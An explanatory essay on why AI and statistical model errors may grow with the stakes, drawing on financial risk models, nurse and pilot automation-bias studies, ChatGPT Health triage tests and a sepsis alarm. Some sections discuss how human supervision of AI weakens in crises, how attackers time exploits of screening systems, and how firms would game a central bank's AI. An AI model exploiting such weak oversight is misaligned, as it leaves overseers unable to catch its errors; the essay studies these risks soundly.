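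More data might not be enough. Because the first bank to leave does best, each bank's decision depends on what it expects the others to do, and the same market conditions may or may not end in a panic. Danielsson and Uthemann add that banks don't tell anyone how they would respond to stress and probably don't know themselves, so no dataset contains this information. They compare the resulting errors to those of risk models, which an earlier study found least reliable under stress.

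Software could make some of these reactions easier to observe. Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks connect their own AI to the systems that private banks use. A central bank could then present those systems with an imaginary shock, combine their responses, and feed the result back to see what they do next. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, also suggests that central banks commit to stepping in if prices fall by a stated amount, which would rule out some strategies that pay only in a deeper crash. Both ideas would give a model more regular patterns to learn. But firms would have an incentive to game the central bank's AI too, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect it would not withstand Goodhart's law.

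This problem arises only when the thing being predicted can react. Traffic reacts both to the fire and to the app, but a tumour does not grow differently because a radiologist has started using AI.

### Opponents who choose the moment

An attacker such as a hostile state can wait to hit a payment system until the damage would be greatest, whereas a storm hits at a random time. Danielsson notes that financial stress is easy to observe from outside, for example in how much prices swing and how heavily banks draw on central bank loans. An attacker can also create the stress first, by spreading a false report that a bank is failing or by disabling a smaller firm. When the attack comes, the people who would respond to it are already busy with the crisis.

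Even if a system that screens for attacks always misses the same share of them, the timing of attacks can greatly increase the harm. Suppose a missed attack does one unit of harm on an ordinary day and 10,000 units on the one day in 1,000 when markets are in crisis. A missed attack then does about 11 units of harm on average if attacks arrive at random, but 10,000 if attackers always wait for a crisis. An evaluator who knew the exact miss rate but took the stakes from ordinary days would greatly underestimate the harm.

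The miss rate may rise as well. An attacker may be able to use a flaw in the screening system only once, because the defenders will fix it afterwards. The attacker therefore has reason to save it for the day when it will do the most damage, and to use well-known tricks, or nothing, until then. The defenders would build up a good record on ordinary days by stopping easy attacks. Danielsson warns of a similar false comfort in finance, where each attack the system absorbs persuades the authorities that attacks of that size are manageable.

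He infers this from attackers' incentives, without a record of how often they have actually waited. A thief who needs money this week won't wait years for a crisis, and an attacker who keeps a flaw in reserve may lose it to a routine software update. The explanation also doesn't apply where there is no opponent, as with most medical diagnosis.

### Hard cases that people bring to the system

Users also influence which cases a system gets. Suppose a diagnostic system correctly diagnoses 96% of a clinic's ordinary patients, but only half of the patients who baffle its doctors, who make up 2% of the total. Tested on all the patients, it is right about 95% of the time. But if the doctors consult it only when they are baffled, it is wrong half the time. Some of those patients will have trivial complaints, but others are likely to have serious illnesses that several doctors have failed to identify.

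There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* mentions a news report about a family who turned to ChatGPT because doctors had long misdiagnosed a relative's rare neurological disease, and it helped them find the right diagnosis. Families it didn't help are less likely to make the news, so the story doesn't show how often ChatGPT succeeds in such cases.

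Organisations may do something similar more gradually. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that once AI has earned trust on routine tasks, managers are tempted to save money by using it for important tasks that suit it less, such as advice in a crisis. Danielsson compares this to the Peter principle, the idea that companies promote people who do well until they reach a job they can't do. He doubts promises never to use AI for a given purpose, because organisations rarely keep them if breaking them saves enough money.

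People can also abandon a system when the stakes rise. At an event Danielsson organised after the 2008 crisis, a person who had been a senior decision-maker during it said, "We used the models until we didn't." If users reliably stopped in time, a model's errors in a crisis would do no harm. There is also no selection when a system handles every case, as when a hospital runs the same software on every scan.

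When people bring their hardest cases to a system, their own judgement is a weak alternative. Most doctors see only a few patients with a given rare disease in their career. A system that correctly diagnoses half of the patients who baffle them may be well worth consulting, as long as they don't expect it to be right 95% of the time.

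## Why human supervision weakens at the same moments

A bad route does no harm if the driver notices it in time. Many organisations rely on this and have a person check what an AI system produces. How much protection they get depends on how often that person misses the system's errors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{system errs}) \times P(\text{nobody corrects it} \mid \text{system errs})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The second probability covers only the cases where the system has erred. People may do much worse on those cases after seeing the system's wrong answer than they would alone.

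If the AI errs twice as often and people miss twice the share of its errors, harm becomes four times as likely. The navigation app errs on 1% of routine trips and 30% of crisis trips. Suppose drivers miss 20% of the bad routes on routine trips, because they know the roads well, but 80% in smoke and heavy traffic. An uncorrected error then occurs on 0.2% of routine trips and 24% of crisis trips. Uncorrected errors are therefore 120 times as common in a crisis, although the app's own errors are only 30 times as common.

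With the same stakes as before, expected harm is 2.40 units per trip, compared with 3.01 if drivers followed every route. Drivers catch 78% of bad routes, because nearly all bad routes occur on routine trips, but they prevent only 20% of the harm.

### Nurses with good and bad advice

Researchers including Mike Rayo and Dane Morey of Ohio State University measured how nurses respond to AI advice of varying quality, and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. They used Joint Activity Testing, a method they had developed to test people and an AI system together on cases where the AI does well, moderately or badly. Ohio State's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) describes the study as one of the largest experiments of its kind.

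About 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases. They rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, and did well if they gave high ratings to emergencies and low ratings to the rest. Sometimes they had no AI help. Otherwise they saw the AI's predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, a display of vital signs on which the AI had marked the relevant data, or both.

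AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that nurses did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages measure changes in how well nurses told emergencies from other cases. If nurses without AI rated emergencies three points higher than other patients on average, the best predictions would widen that gap to nearly five points. The worst would shrink it to almost nothing or reverse it, so that nurses worried more about patients in less danger.

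A hospital that looked only at the average could easily miss this. We can take the midpoint of each range and assume, for simplicity, that every prediction is either very good or very misleading. If 10% were misleading, nurses would do about 43% better on average, and the hospital would have good reason to buy the tool, even though its nurses would no longer be able to recognise an emergency when the prediction was misleading.

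When the nurses saw misleading predictions for cases that nurses found easy, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Separate tests of the nurses and the algorithm had suggested that they would work well together, since the nurses might be expected to catch the algorithm's errors on some of these easy cases.

Suppose an algorithm is wrong about 10% of patients, and nurses working alone misjudge 5% of those patients. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 0.5% of all patients will suffer an uncorrected error. But if the wrong prediction persuades nurses half the time, the true figure is at least 5%. An evaluator can discover this only by showing nurses the wrong predictions and seeing what they do.

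The researchers' follow-up analysis suggested that the nurses could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. They had not stopped trying or deliberately left the decision to the AI, so telling them to pay more attention might not help much. Marking the relevant data made no significant difference when nurses also saw a prediction. Without a prediction, the markings swayed nurses in the same way predictions did, though less strongly.

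Pilots have made similar mistakes with much simpler machines. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow an automated aid despite other evidence. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a flight simulator experiment in which researchers made the cockpit's warning display falsely announce an engine fire. They had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the display alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

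The nurse experiment has limits as evidence about crises. Most participants were students, and they rated old cases instead of treating patients. The researchers varied the quality of the advice and showed that bad advice leads people to make errors they would otherwise avoid. They did not test whether people miss more bad advice in an emergency than on a quiet day, but older research on automation gives reasons to think people do.

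### Skills that fade and attention that drifts

Designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave operators with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

Experiments on attention have shown that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An operator will therefore monitor a machine poorly if it has worked well for a long time. Managers sometimes require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The machine can also compensate for a developing fault, so the readings look normal until it no longer can.

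Taking over from a machine is harder still, because manual skills deteriorate without practice and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that those who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. A fault probably also calls for unusual actions, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than usual.

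A driver who has followed the navigation app for years is in much the same position on the night of the wildfire. The app has been right so often that the driver no longer looks at the map and may have forgotten the back roads. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Her argument rests on studies of attention and skill and on experience in industrial plants, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

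### Help when work is light, burden when it is heavy

Automation can also take up people's time when they have least to spare. Earl Wiener of the University of Miami, who studied pilots, called this clumsy automation. Woods and Sarter (1998) explain it in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* by what they call the escalation principle. As a situation becomes more unusual, urgent or serious, people have to watch more things, find more information and talk to each other more. Any effort they spend operating the machine or working out what it is doing competes with those tasks.

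An autopilot reduces the crew's work during a long cruise at high altitude, when they have little else to do. If air traffic control changes the runway during the descent, the pilots may have to reprogram the flight computer while preparing to land.

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports on a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft overall but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. In the slides *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener reported that workload could go up or down, and that crews spent less time looking outside in the airspace around airports, where traffic is usually heaviest.

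Checking an AI system's output takes time too. Suppose a nurse needs two minutes to check an alert and can spare 30 minutes an hour. She can check all 15 alerts that arrive in an hour on a quiet shift, but only a quarter of the 60 that arrive on a busy one. If she catches 90% of the errors in the alerts she checks, the share of all errors she catches falls from 90% to 22.5%, even though her skill and attention haven't changed. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made overall performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

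### Trust earned on routine work

People who have watched a system get hundreds of cases right have good reason to check it less. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a large US airline for *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* and found that they felt more comfortable with automation as they gained experience with it. This is a problem only if people gain their experience on easier cases than the ones where they later rely on the system, as Danielsson and Uthemann expect to happen at financial authorities.

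They also doubt that the authorities can protect themselves by using AI only for advice. Officials may not understand how the AI arrived at its picture of the financial system. If the AI then presents one option that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous, they may have no real choice but to accept its advice. Once an authority depends on the AI for vital work, it may also find that switching the AI off is too dangerous.

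Improving the app's average accuracy can therefore increase the harm in a crisis. Suppose an update cuts the app's routine error rate from 1% to 0.1% but leaves its crisis error rate at 30%. Its overall accuracy rises from 98.97% to 99.87%. Because drivers were already catching most of the routine errors, the update prevents less than 0.002 units of harm per trip. If drivers trust the improved app slightly more and miss 80.1% of its crisis errors instead of 80%, the extra harm is greater than the harm prevented.

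Some experiments suggest how much a good reputation increases trust. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) draws on three in which people recruited online predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a program. In one, participants agreed with the program about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate and about 82% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, although its observed accuracy was 80% in both cases. If the share of crisis errors that drivers miss rose in the same proportion, from 80% to about 87%, expected harm would rise by about 9%.

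That would be a modest increase, and the evidence for it is weak. Speed dating is very different from an evacuation, and participants may have agreed with the program partly because they would have given the same answer without it. The experiments also can't show how years of routine success affect a professional's vigilance.

Tajima's model suggests that higher accuracy is usually worth the extra trust. It multiplies how much people rely on the AI by how often the AI is wrong. For inexperienced nurses on complex tasks, raising the AI's accuracy from 50% to 70% cuts the predicted error rate from about 41% to 26%, because reliance grows much more slowly than the AI's errors fall. Tajima assumed the effects of experience and complexity instead of estimating them, so the exact figures are only illustrative. But the model uses a single accuracy for each kind of task, so it doesn't capture the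 danger in the app example, which comes from an update that improves routine trips but not crisis trips.

### When people do catch errors

Experts often correct automation successfully. Woods and Sarter found that pilots and their airlines had developed policies, teamwork and personal tricks for dealing with awkward equipment, including knowing when to switch it off. Crews also misunderstood the automation on ordinary flights, usually without serious consequences. An accident typically required several other problems, such as fatigue, poor teamwork or a situation the crew had not trained for. Some of these are more likely in an emergency, so a good record on ordinary flights is only partly reassuring about emergencies.

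The evidence on whether experience protects people from bad AI advice is mixed. Tajima cites an experiment in which 223 doctors and nurses assessed wounds with AI advice. Correct advice raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold. Incorrect advice made people less accurate, but those who had worked longer were less susceptible to it. According to the paper on the nurse experiment, years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Both claims can be true if experience helps on average but many experienced people still follow bad advice.

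Some professionals also say they would never trust AI in dangerous cases, but they may not keep to that limit. Nurses interviewed for *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China* accepted AI for repetitive, low-risk work but rejected it for emergencies and clinical decisions. In *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses in the human-machine collaborative*, emergency nurses wanted to get better at judging AI output against a patient's symptoms and their own experience. AI's success in routine work would do little damage if nurses kept to these limits, but the pilots in the simulator also knew the right rule and broke it when the warning appeared.

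Better design may be more dependable than good intentions. Aviation Today mentions another study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews in the comparison group, which suggests that equipment affects how readily crews act. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman blames accidents on machines that give people too little feedback during operation, not on the amount of automation. For example, an autopilot that showed how much it was correcting to keep the aircraft level could alert the crew to a fault while the autopilot could still compensate.

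Bainbridge likewise wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She thought the machine should shut down automatically where stopping is cheap and simple, so that nobody has to take over in a hurry. She warned against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. Nobody can program a simulator with an unforeseen fault, so for such faults she recommended that operators practise general problem-solving strategies instead of memorising responses.

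## What measurements in finance and medicine show

Finding out whether errors rise with stakes requires records of both for the same cases, and finance and medicine come closest to having them. Banks forecast the risk of their investments both on calm days and during crashes, and doctors have guidelines on which conditions are emergencies. Financial models do seem to become less dependable in a crisis, although the main study measured their errors only indirectly. Medical researchers can check each answer directly, but their results conflict and depend heavily on which emergencies they chose.

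### How far risk models disagree

Most of the financial evidence concerns Value-at-Risk, a forecast of how much an investment could lose on a bad day. If $100 of shares has a one-day 99% Value-at-Risk of $5, the loss should exceed $5 on only one day in 100. Banks use these forecasts to choose investments, and regulators use them to decide how much capital a bank must hold.

Nobody can look up the true figure afterwards. If the shares lose $8, the forecast may have been too low, or this may have been the one bad day in 100. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) therefore measured how much models disagree. The researchers applied six widely used models to the same stock on the same day and divided the highest forecast by the lowest. This risk ratio is 1 if all six models agree, and 2.5 if their forecasts range from $4 to $10. The data covered 439 US financial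 companies that ranked among the 100 largest at some point between 1970 and 2012.

The models disagree because they weight past days differently. Suppose a stock typically moves by 1% a day for four years and then falls 20% in one day. One of the six models weights each of the last 1,000 trading days equally, so its Value-at-Risk on $100 rises only from $2.33 to about $2.75. Another gives the most recent day 6% of the weight, so its forecast rises from $2.33 to about $11.60, more than four times the first model's.

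Across all stocks and days, the ratio averaged 2.26. Half the stocks had at least one day when it reached 7.62 or more, and the highest value for any stock was 71.43.

A high ratio doesn't show which model is wrong, but it does guarantee some error. Suppose the highest forecast, *H*, is four times the lowest, *L*. If the true risk, *v*, is twice *L*, both forecasts are off by a factor of two, and any other true value puts one of them further off. In general,

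$$\max\left(\frac{H}{v}, \frac{v}{L}\right) \ge \sqrt{\frac{H}{L}}$$

so at least one model is wrong by a factor of at least the square root of the risk ratio. The table applies this to the highest ratios that Danielsson and colleagues found for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

| Episode | Highest risk ratio | Least possible error of the worst model |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 crash | 9.52 | factor of 3.1 |
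| 2008 crisis | 6.74 | factor of 2.6 |
| 1998 crisis | 4.73 | factor of 2.2 |
| 1977 crash | 2.64 | factor of 1.6 |
| 1981 recession | 2.23 | factor of 1.5 |
| 1990 recession | 2.06 | factor of 1.4 |
| 1980 recession | 2.05 | factor of 1.4 |
| 2001 recession | 2.02 | factor of 1.4 |

The ratio stayed near 2 in the four ordinary recessions, even though many people lost their jobs. It rose much higher in 1987, 1998 and 2008, when financial markets were in turmoil.

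Comparing periods by their highest single day is crude, so Danielsson and colleagues also built 1,000 portfolios with random weights and compared the average ratio in each episode with the average over the year before. The ratio was higher during every episode except the 1990 recession, but the difference was statistically significant only in 1987, 1998 and 2008.

No single model accounts for the pattern, though one contributes more than the paper's phrase "almost invariant" suggests. Removing that model, which gave the highest forecasts on average, lowers the 2008 peak for the S&P 500 from 6.74 to 4.44, still about twice the level in an ordinary recession.

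Danielsson and colleagues also compared the ratio with the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, and found a correlation of only 0.19. Past values of the VIX helped to predict later disagreement between the models, but past disagreement did not help to predict the VIX. On this basis, the 2014 working paper, which is the source of the specific ratios, described model disagreement as "caused by" market uncertainty. The abstract of the journal version, *Model risk of risk models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2016), says only that disagreement increases with uncertainty. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since one thing can help predict another without causing it.

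Fritzsch, Timphus and Weiß (2023) found a similar pattern in models of whole portfolios. The models disagreed especially strongly in crises, and almost all of the disagreement came from the choice of copula, the part of a model that describes how the prices of different assets move together.

### From disagreement to error

Risk models can all be wrong even when they agree. JP Morgan's share price had a daily volatility of 1.0% before the 2008 crisis and 5.2% during it. Danielsson and colleagues point out that a model that ignores such a change will underestimate the risk before a crisis and overestimate it afterward. The models mostly agreed about JP Morgan in the years before 2008, when all of them may have been badly wrong. An error in those years could also do a lot of harm, because a bank that knew the true risk would still have had time to sell.

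A more direct test would count the days on which losses exceeded the forecast. Danielsson and colleagues preferred the risk ratio partly because crises provide little data. The 1987 episode lasted about four months. Even with a perfect 99% forecast, losses would exceed it about once in that time on average, so two or three such days could be bad luck.

The models also disagreed more when forecasting rarer losses. The ratio was generally closer to 1 for a measure based on the worst 5% of days than for one based on the worst 1%. In 2013, the Basel Committee proposed a measure meant to capture extreme losses better, which used the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, estimated from overlapping ten-day periods. Under this method, the average ratio for the S&P 500 rose from 1.76 to 2.63, mainly because the overlap makes each extreme day appear in the data ten times.

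All six models are conventional statistical formulas, not AI. Danielsson has criticized them since at least 2008, when he argued in *Blame the models* that they suit frequent small events but not those that threaten the whole financial system. A November 2024 post on his site, Models and Risk, called them "least reliable when they are needed the most", which is nearly what he now says about AI.

The argument applies to AI to the extent that AI also has to learn about crises from data that contain very few of them. A more flexible model might perform better in a crash, just as some AI weather models beat physics-based ones on record heat, but it might also perform worse. Finding out would require testing AI forecasts on the same crises, using models whose training data did not include them.

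### ChatGPT Health and the emergency room

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it that month on triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Doctors wrote 60 short case descriptions covering 30 medical scenarios, each with and without data such as lab results. The researchers ran every description under 16 conditions that varied the patient's race and gender, whether a statement played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

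This produced 960 responses, in each of which the system had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency room immediately. Three physicians had decided on the right answers beforehand. The results below are for the half of the scenarios that had only one acceptable answer.

| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
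|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | 65% | – |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Emergency room now | 64 | 48% | – | 52% |

Readers have disagreed about two of these numbers. Ramaswamy and colleagues write in their abstract that the most dangerous failures were in "non-urgent presentations (35%) and emergency conditions (48%)", which could be either accuracy rates or error rates. The medical reference service epocrates (2026) took them as error rates in *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. The American Academy of Family Physicians reported in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that the system was too cautious in 65% of non-urgent cases and not cautious enough in 52% of emergencies. The supplementary tables in Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper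 show that the Academy was correct and that 35% and 48% are the shares the system got right.

Errors were therefore most common at both ends of the scale. In TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who took no part in the study, said that language models are "least safe at the clinical extremes". A peer reviewer of Ramaswamy's paper saw a bias toward the middle of the scale and thought it probably came from the mix of cases in the training data. A system with that bias will send some healthy people to the doctor, which usually wastes an appointment, and tell some emergency patients to wait, which can kill them.

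An overall average would have hidden how often ChatGPT Health made errors in emergencies. It gave an acceptable answer in 81% of all 960 responses, partly because some scenarios allowed two answers, and it was right 96% of the time on those. Even a system that always answered "within 24 to 48 hours" would have scored 63%. If an error in an emergency does 100 times as much harm as any other error, the stakes-weighted error rate is 47%, compared with 19% unweighted.

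### Two scenarios behind one percentage

The 52% comes from only two scenarios, so it is limited evidence that errors rise with stakes. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the system underestimated the urgency of a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. Running a scenario 32 times with small changes shows how consistently the system handles that scenario, but reveals little about how it handles other emergencies.

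The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies separately from the 960 responses: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta. The system sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 responses to these cases.

Adding these responses to the others lowers the error rate in emergencies from 52% to 17%. The rate in all other cases is 16%, so the link between errors and stakes almost disappears. A fair estimate would require data on how often real patients have an obvious emergency and how often they have one that is still developing.

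The measured error rate also depends on which answers count as correct. In twelve more scenarios, including appendicitis and internal bleeding, the physicians accepted either going to the emergency room or seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The system gave one of these answers 99.5% of the time. A stricter panel that accepted only the emergency room for some of these scenarios could have found a very different error rate.

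The asthma case shows how a grave condition can look mild. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The patient's most forceful breath was well below its usual strength, and the blood's carbon dioxide level was a sign that the lungs might soon fail. The system advised seeing a doctor within a day or two, and in explaining this advice it repeatedly mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In one response to the ketoacidosis case, it correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis but still told the patient to wait.

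More information helped mainly when less was at stake. Among patients who could safely stay at home, accuracy rose from 5% when the message described only symptoms to 66% when it also included data such as lab results and vital signs. But all five ketoacidosis errors occurred when the message included such data. In those responses, the system cited some of the patient's normal readings as reassuring. There were only two emergency scenarios, so this pattern may be a coincidence.

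ChatGPT Health also has a safeguard for suicidal users, a message that directs them to crisis help. If anything, the message appeared slightly less often when the risk was highest. It appeared in 17% of responses to the three highest-risk scenarios, in which the patient was actively suicidal and had thought of a method, and in 24% of responses to the three scenarios that the researchers ranked next. One of the highest-risk patients got the message all 16 times when describing only symptoms, and never when lab results and vital signs were included.

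### Did the answer format cause the errors?

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test was too much like an exam. The prompt told the system to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. A worried patient would not write that way, and a competent clinician would ask follow-up questions.

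To see how much the format mattered, researchers tested five leading models of early 2026 on 17 scenarios of their own. Accuracy was 63.6% with exam-style instructions and 70.1% when the models received an ordinary message and could reply in their own words. Every model recognised ketoacidosis as an emergency every time in both formats.

The format had its largest effect on the asthma case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave each model the same clinical details 25 times requiring it to pick a lettered answer and 25 times letting it answer in free text. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the 25 lettered answers and in all 25 free-text answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25. Two Claude models from Anthropic correctly recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

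A patient who read GPT-5.2's free-text reply would have gone to hospital, but most of its lettered answers would have counted as errors. This is strong evidence that a triage test can produce failures that patients would never see.

Other results in the same paper support the opposite conclusion. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested the symptom-only versions of the original asthma and ketoacidosis prompts. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 runs, even though the prompts required it to answer with a letter. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 16 of 32 runs, and in only 3 of the 16 runs whose prompts included a statement playing down the symptoms.

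They then removed the exam-style instructions from one variant of these prompts. With the full original prompt, the five models clearly recommended emergency care in 6 of 10 runs. With only the patient's own information, they did so in 1 of 20, and the two judges disagreed about another two. The advice became less urgent without the instructions, the opposite of what happened in the main asthma experiment. The format matters a lot but can push the results in either direction, so the paper's title is too strong.

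Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their retest. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region, and language models judged the free-text answers without any human clinicians. The two judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the models under test. The two studies probably used different models. According to the notes of Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5 mini, a small model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, so some of the difference may come from the model rather than the format.

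OpenAI made a similar objection. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said that ChatGPT Health is designed for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions. It added that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still working on safety before a wider release.

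Follow-up questions could well help, but real patients also introduce errors. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study in which a language model gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice when tested by itself, but was far less accurate when real people supplied the information. Some people left out details or misunderstood the first answer, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or answered differently when symptoms were similar. A patient who is short of breath and frightened may have even more trouble describing what is wrong. Neither the original test nor the retest included such a patient, so the error rate in real emergencies could be higher or lower than in either test.

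### A hospital alarm during COVID-19

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, many US hospitals had software from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned the software off because it was producing spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) explains that COVID-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever had been a useful warning of sepsis, but many of the new patients had a fever because of the virus.

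Wong and colleagues (2021) counted the software's alerts in 24 US hospitals before and during the pandemic. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day more than doubled, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

More alerts don't necessarily mean more errors, because patients with severe COVID-19 were in danger and some of the extra alerts may have been justified. The count also doesn't show whether the software missed more cases of sepsis. But each false alarm took up staff time when hospitals had little to spare, so even a constant rate of false alarms could have done more harm than usual. The case is also old by AI standards, and the software was much simpler than a current language model.

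### Why severe disease can be easier to spot

A disease often becomes easier to detect as it gets worse. This is part of the spectrum effect, in which a test's accuracy varies with the mix of patients. Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978, in an article on why so many promising diagnostic tests later disappointed doctors. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance that bowel cancers can release. A test like this looks more accurate in patients with advanced cancer than in those with small tumours.

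Suppose a test detects 95% of advanced tumours and 50% of early ones. In a study where 80% of the patients have advanced tumours, it detects 86% of all tumours. In a clinic where 80% of the tumours are early, it detects 59%. The study's average overstates the test's performance in the clinic because the study included too many severe cases. Danielsson has the opposite worry about AI, that its average looks good because it includes too few severe cases.

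The ChatGPT Health results partly fit the spectrum effect. The system made no errors on textbook emergencies, which Ramaswamy and colleagues describe as having unmistakable findings, but it erred in about half its responses on emergencies that were still developing. The retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues also suggests that emergencies can be easier than other cases. When the models could answer freely, they were right about ketoacidosis every time and about asthma 90% of the time, compared with 70% across all 17 scenarios.

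Even if errors are rarer in severe cases, the average doesn't necessarily overstate the harm, because the stakes depend on what a correct answer could still change rather than on severity. If a system misses an early cancer, the patient may lose the chance of a cure. A patient with advanced cancer may have few treatment options even if the system detects it, and a doctor will probably notice the disease soon if it doesn't.

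The same is true of emergencies. If someone collapses with a stroke, their relatives may call an ambulance whatever a chatbot tells them. A person with asthma who can still speak in full sentences is more likely to be unsure and to follow its advice. A correct answer might then get them treated before they go into respiratory failure at home. A system could be more accurate for sicker patients and still make most of its errors in the cases where its advice matters most.

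### Where errors rise, stay flat or fall

Errors tend to become less frequent as stakes rise when danger makes the warning signs stronger and those signs keep their usual meaning. A major stroke, for example, often causes sudden weakness on one side of the body, and it looks much the same now as it did in the training data. A developer can also make errors less frequent at high stakes by putting extra effort into a known danger.

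A safeguard can fail to increase with danger when the danger leaves little trace in the data the system uses. The financial models use share prices, and their disagreement stayed near its usual level in recessions when many people lost their jobs but markets were not in turmoil. This can also happen when a safeguard responds to something other than danger. ChatGPT Health's crisis message seems to do this, since it could appear or disappear when lab results were added to the same patient's story.

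Errors are most likely to rise when the dangerous event also changes what the data mean. In a crash, four years of calm prices become a poor guide to the next day, and during the pandemic, fever became a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis. Errors can also rise without this change if the system avoids extreme answers, because the most serious cases call for the most extreme advice.

In a developing emergency, by contrast, the warning signs still point to the same conditions, but they are weak, and most people who show them will turn out to have something less serious. It is therefore reasonable for a system trained on typical patients to favor the milder explanation. To test such a system properly, researchers would have to follow patients from their first message until the outcome is known, then compare the early advice with what happened to them.

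## How much testing it takes to find rare failures

An evaluator can compare errors in severe cases with errors in ordinary ones only if the test contains enough severe cases. If one in 1,000 of the navigation app's trips is a crisis trip, a random test of 1,000 trips includes one on average but has a 37% chance of including none (0.999^1000). In that case, the app could get every test trip right even if it fails on every crisis trip.

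### The rule of three

A few crisis trips are usually enough to show that a system is bad. The original app errs on 30% of them, so ten crisis trips would reveal at least one error 97% of the time. A random test would need about 10,000 trips to include ten crisis trips. The evaluator would also have to look at the crisis trips separately, because they would add only about three errors to the 100 or so on routine trips.

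Showing that a system is good takes many more. Suppose the app makes no errors on *n* crisis trips. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives

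$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass all *n* trials less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/*n*, because that chance also depends on how reliable the system seemed before the test.

To show that the app's error rate in crises is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 crisis trips without an error, or some 300,000 trips if they are sampled at random. Even a 1% error rate may be too high, because with stakes 10,000 times the usual, crisis trips would still cause ten times as much harm in total as routine ones. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 crisis trips or three million random ones.

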